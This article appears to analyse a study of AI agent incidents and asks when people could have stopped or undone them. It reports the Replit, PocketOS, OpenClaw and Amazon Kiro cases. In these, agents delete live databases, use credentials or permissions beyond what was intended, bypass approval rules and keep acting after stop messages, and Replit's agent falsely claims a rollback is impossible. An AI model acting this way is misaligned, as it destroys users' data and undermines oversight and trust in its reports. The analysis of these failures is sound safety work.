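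When people had no time to intervene with a low-autonomy system, it was usually because the output reached its audience immediately. For example, Apple's AI announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Agents work in a sequence of steps, which should give a person time to step in, but in the recorded cases the agent finished before anyone could.

Failed interventions at low autonomy tend to involve chatbots that continue despite a user's objections. More autonomous systems keep taking real actions while people try to stop them. For example, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not bring back technicians who were already on the road.

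False statements by AI and mistaken actions by agents differ most in how people can repair them. A company can correct a false statement, though the correction may not last. Microsoft's Copilot repeated false accusations against a German journalist three days after their removal. An agent's action, however, may have destroyed what someone would need to reverse it. Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

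The largest contrast in the table, 1% against 22%, follows partly from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every step nearly always has some chance to intervene. Undetected failures may make up a smaller share of the high-autonomy group because quiet mistakes inside a company rarely reach a newspaper. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new products. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences.

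All 12 failure modes appear in both groups, so each can occur even under close supervision. The paper argues from this that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. The incidents don't establish that, because close supervision could still make every kind of failure rarer or less harmful.

### Replit: a freeze nobody could enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin's team had not realised that the app's development and live versions shared one database. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin declared a code freeze, during which nothing should change, and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capitals. After some database queries returned empty results, the agent responded by running commands that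 deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin found out about the deletion only after it was complete. The last chance to prevent it was before the agent ran the commands, and even then Lemkin could only have given the agent another instruction. SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

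The damage could still be undone, although the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin eventually got the data back. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it probably had no basis for its answer. The false answer was dangerous because a user who believed it would have had no reason to try the rollback.

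Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. NDTV reports that Replit was also separating development databases from live ones and building a planning mode in which the agent can only chat. SaaStr thinks the separation would have protected its live data but doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

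PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent's credentials did not match, and it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that a single request deleted the database and the backups attached to the volume in nine seconds.

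The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. Wang and colleagues report that PocketOS had obtained the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offers tokens with narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

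Abdelwahab also explains why the deletion took effect immediately. Railway gave customers 48 hours to change their minds when they deleted a volume on its website, but it applied no delay when a program sent the same request. This is good evidence for the taxonomy's central claim that what people can stop or undo depends on how companies set up an agent and not only on its model. The model also mattered, because one that had stopped to ask about the credentials would not have deleted anything.

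That question was a person's last realistic chance to prevent the deletion. The mismatch was a blocker, and anyone at PocketOS who heard about it could have supplied the right credentials. Once the agent had sent the request, nobody could have understood it and reacted in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, but Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Those survived because the token gave the agent no way to delete them. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reports.

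Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those that programs request, and has added a delay for backups. Abdelwahab writes that the problem therefore can't happen again. The delays do prevent instant deletion, but they help only if someone notices the pending deletion in time.

When Crane's team asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent similarly said it had panicked. These widely reported confessions are poor evidence of what caused the deletions. A model writes them afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback existed.

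### OpenClaw: stop messages that did not stop it

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked hers to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". She had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks.

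The real inbox was much larger. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises earlier material to make room in the model's limited working context, and that the summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue also told other users that part of the cause remained unclear.

A screenshot shows that Yue sent four messages in three minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue then ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended its processes.

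OpenClaw's code suggests why the messages failed. Before the change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness ended a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six single words, such as "stop" or "abort". It treated any other message as ordinary conversation, which the model might or might not act on. None of Yue's messages matched the list. If Yue was running that version, sending only "stop" at 6:01 would probably have ended the run, and it was the last chance to save most of the mail from a phone. Yue had no reason to know that "STOP OPENCLAW" would be handled differently from "stop".

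The developers expanded the list in a release within days. According to the notes for OpenClaw (2026), the list now includes "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and the harness ignores exclamation marks. Three of Yue's four messages would now stop the agent. A natural sentence such as "Stop deleting my emails" still would not, because the harness accepts only exact phrases. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, other messages sent during a run guide the model at its next step. Users can change this setting so that any new message ends the run, which is safer for someone who mostly writes to the agent when something is wrong.

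The agent apologised to Yue and recorded a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval first. But the original instruction was also text for the model to follow, and the model lost it. A rule in permanent memory is less likely to be lost, but the model can still break it.

### When approval would have helped

| Protection | Replit | PocketOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Probably enough, since any change broke the freeze | Enough only if the reviewer could tell that the volume held live data | Enough if the harness enforced it |
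| Narrower access | A separate database for development | A token that worked only on the test system | Permission to read mail but not delete it |
| Working stop control | No help, since Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards | No help in nine seconds | Would have saved much of the mail |
| Undo | Worked, despite the agent's denial | Worked through Railway's separate copies | Possible if the mail went to the trash |

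Requiring human approval would have suited the Replit case best. During a code freeze, a reviewer doesn't need to understand a command to know it should be rejected. Even a distracted reviewer might have questioned why the agent was asking to run one.

At PocketOS, whether a confirmation prompt would have helped depends on its wording. The request that Abdelwahab published contains the word "delete", but it identifies the volume only by a string of characters. A developer who believed the agent was working on a test system could easily have approved it, and reviewers in Anthropic's experiment missed most commands that were more plainly dangerous than this one. A prompt that named the live database and its size would have given the developer a much better chance of catching the mistake. The prompt would also have had to reach a person, because an agent that can send a deletion request can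 usually send the confirmation too.

Yue had asked for an approval step, but it failed because it existed only as an instruction to the model. If the harness had withheld the delete command until Yue pressed a button, compaction could not have removed the requirement.

In other incidents in the taxonomy, approval failed in different ways. Amazon normally requires two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, which let it bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. At a financial firm, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to trick an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The firm did not require approval for exports.

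A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Asking for confirmation would have been enough to prevent this, because the journalist knew whether they wanted to buy any. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. Asking for confirmation might not have been enough there, because the user could have approved the step without realising that it affected someone else.

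### Stopping and undoing instead of approving

An approval step takes a person's time for every action it covers, while a stop control takes almost none until something goes wrong, though someone has to be watching. With a stop control, the damage is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. If an agent deletes one email a second and its owner needs 20 seconds to notice, a stop that works in 2 seconds limits the loss to 22 emails. If the owner has to spend four minutes getting to another computer to stop it, the loss is 260 emails. A stop control can't limit the loss when one command deletes everything, as happened at PocketOS.

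The stop control also has to do what a frightened person expects. According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, Ctrl+C stops everything, while the Escape key is for limited interventions. If a permission request is open, Escape refuses only that request and Copilot continues with the rest of the work. This is useful for an experienced user, but a newcomer may think the agent has stopped. OpenClaw had a more serious fault, because its stop command did nothing while the user's command to compress the conversation was running. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reported a fix in June.

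Undo works even when nobody is watching, and it can make an approval step unnecessary. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's deletions is wrong, and each wrong deletion loses 3,000 minutes. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong ones saves about 24 seconds per prompt on average, so a prompt that takes five seconds to answer is worthwhile. If the company can restore the data in 30 minutes, the average saving falls to about a quarter of a second, and the prompt takes more time than it saves.

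This holds only if someone notices the mistake before the undo period ends. In the same example, the prompt becomes worthwhile again once the chance of noticing in time falls below about 80%. Car rental firms notice within minutes that their bookings have vanished. In the database migration, people might not open the old customer records until the next tax return, so a 48-hour delay would give little protection.

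The agent must also be unable to destroy the copies. PocketOS's attached backups were deleted along with the database, and Antigravity's command skipped the recycle bin. Copilot lets users return to an earlier point in a session, but no such feature can retrieve the 45,000 customer records that left the financial firm. Exports therefore need restricted access or prior approval.

### What incident records cannot show

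Incident databases contain failures that somebody publicised. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue's post about the inbox has had close to 10 million views. Around March 2026, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo described a loss much like the one at PocketOS in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum. Railway's built-in agent, asked to analyse a connection error, had deleted a database and the disk that held its data. That post has no replies. Wang and colleagues expect their sources to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news.

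Searches also miss relevant incidents that the databases contain. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had not selected, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the remaining records would hold about 230 relevant incidents, a third as many as the study analysed. The study's counts are therefore incomplete, but its categories look fairly complete because all 23 incidents fitted the existing failure modes.

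Incident databases contain almost no successful corrections. If agents proposed 100 disastrous deletions, reviewers refused 90 of them, and the other 10 made the news, a database would hold 10 cases in which approval failed and none in which it worked. Incident counts therefore cannot show how often approval fails, or whether it works better than a stop control.

The databases also give no incident rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed. A popular product can have more incidents than a dangerous one because more people use it. An increase over time could come from worse agents, wider use or more interest from journalists.

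Many entries lack the facts that matter most for correction. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of their two sources records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could reverse the result. They had to infer the level of autonomy from news reports, so they coded only two levels. A job counts as high autonomy whether the user approved its plan or saw only a summary, although a user who approved the plan had a chance to prevent the failure.

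Early reports can also stay in the record after the facts have changed. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically classifies news about AI. The AI-generated text of its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes the phrase "permanent data loss", and its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", but both companies got their data back. Wang and colleagues also use PocketOS's deleted backups as an example of what makes reversal impossible, without mentioning that Railway recovered the database.

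The OpenClaw case is less certain. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails. But a command in Yue's screenshot was to "trash" old messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The database's editors created the entry four months after the event and based it on a single news report.
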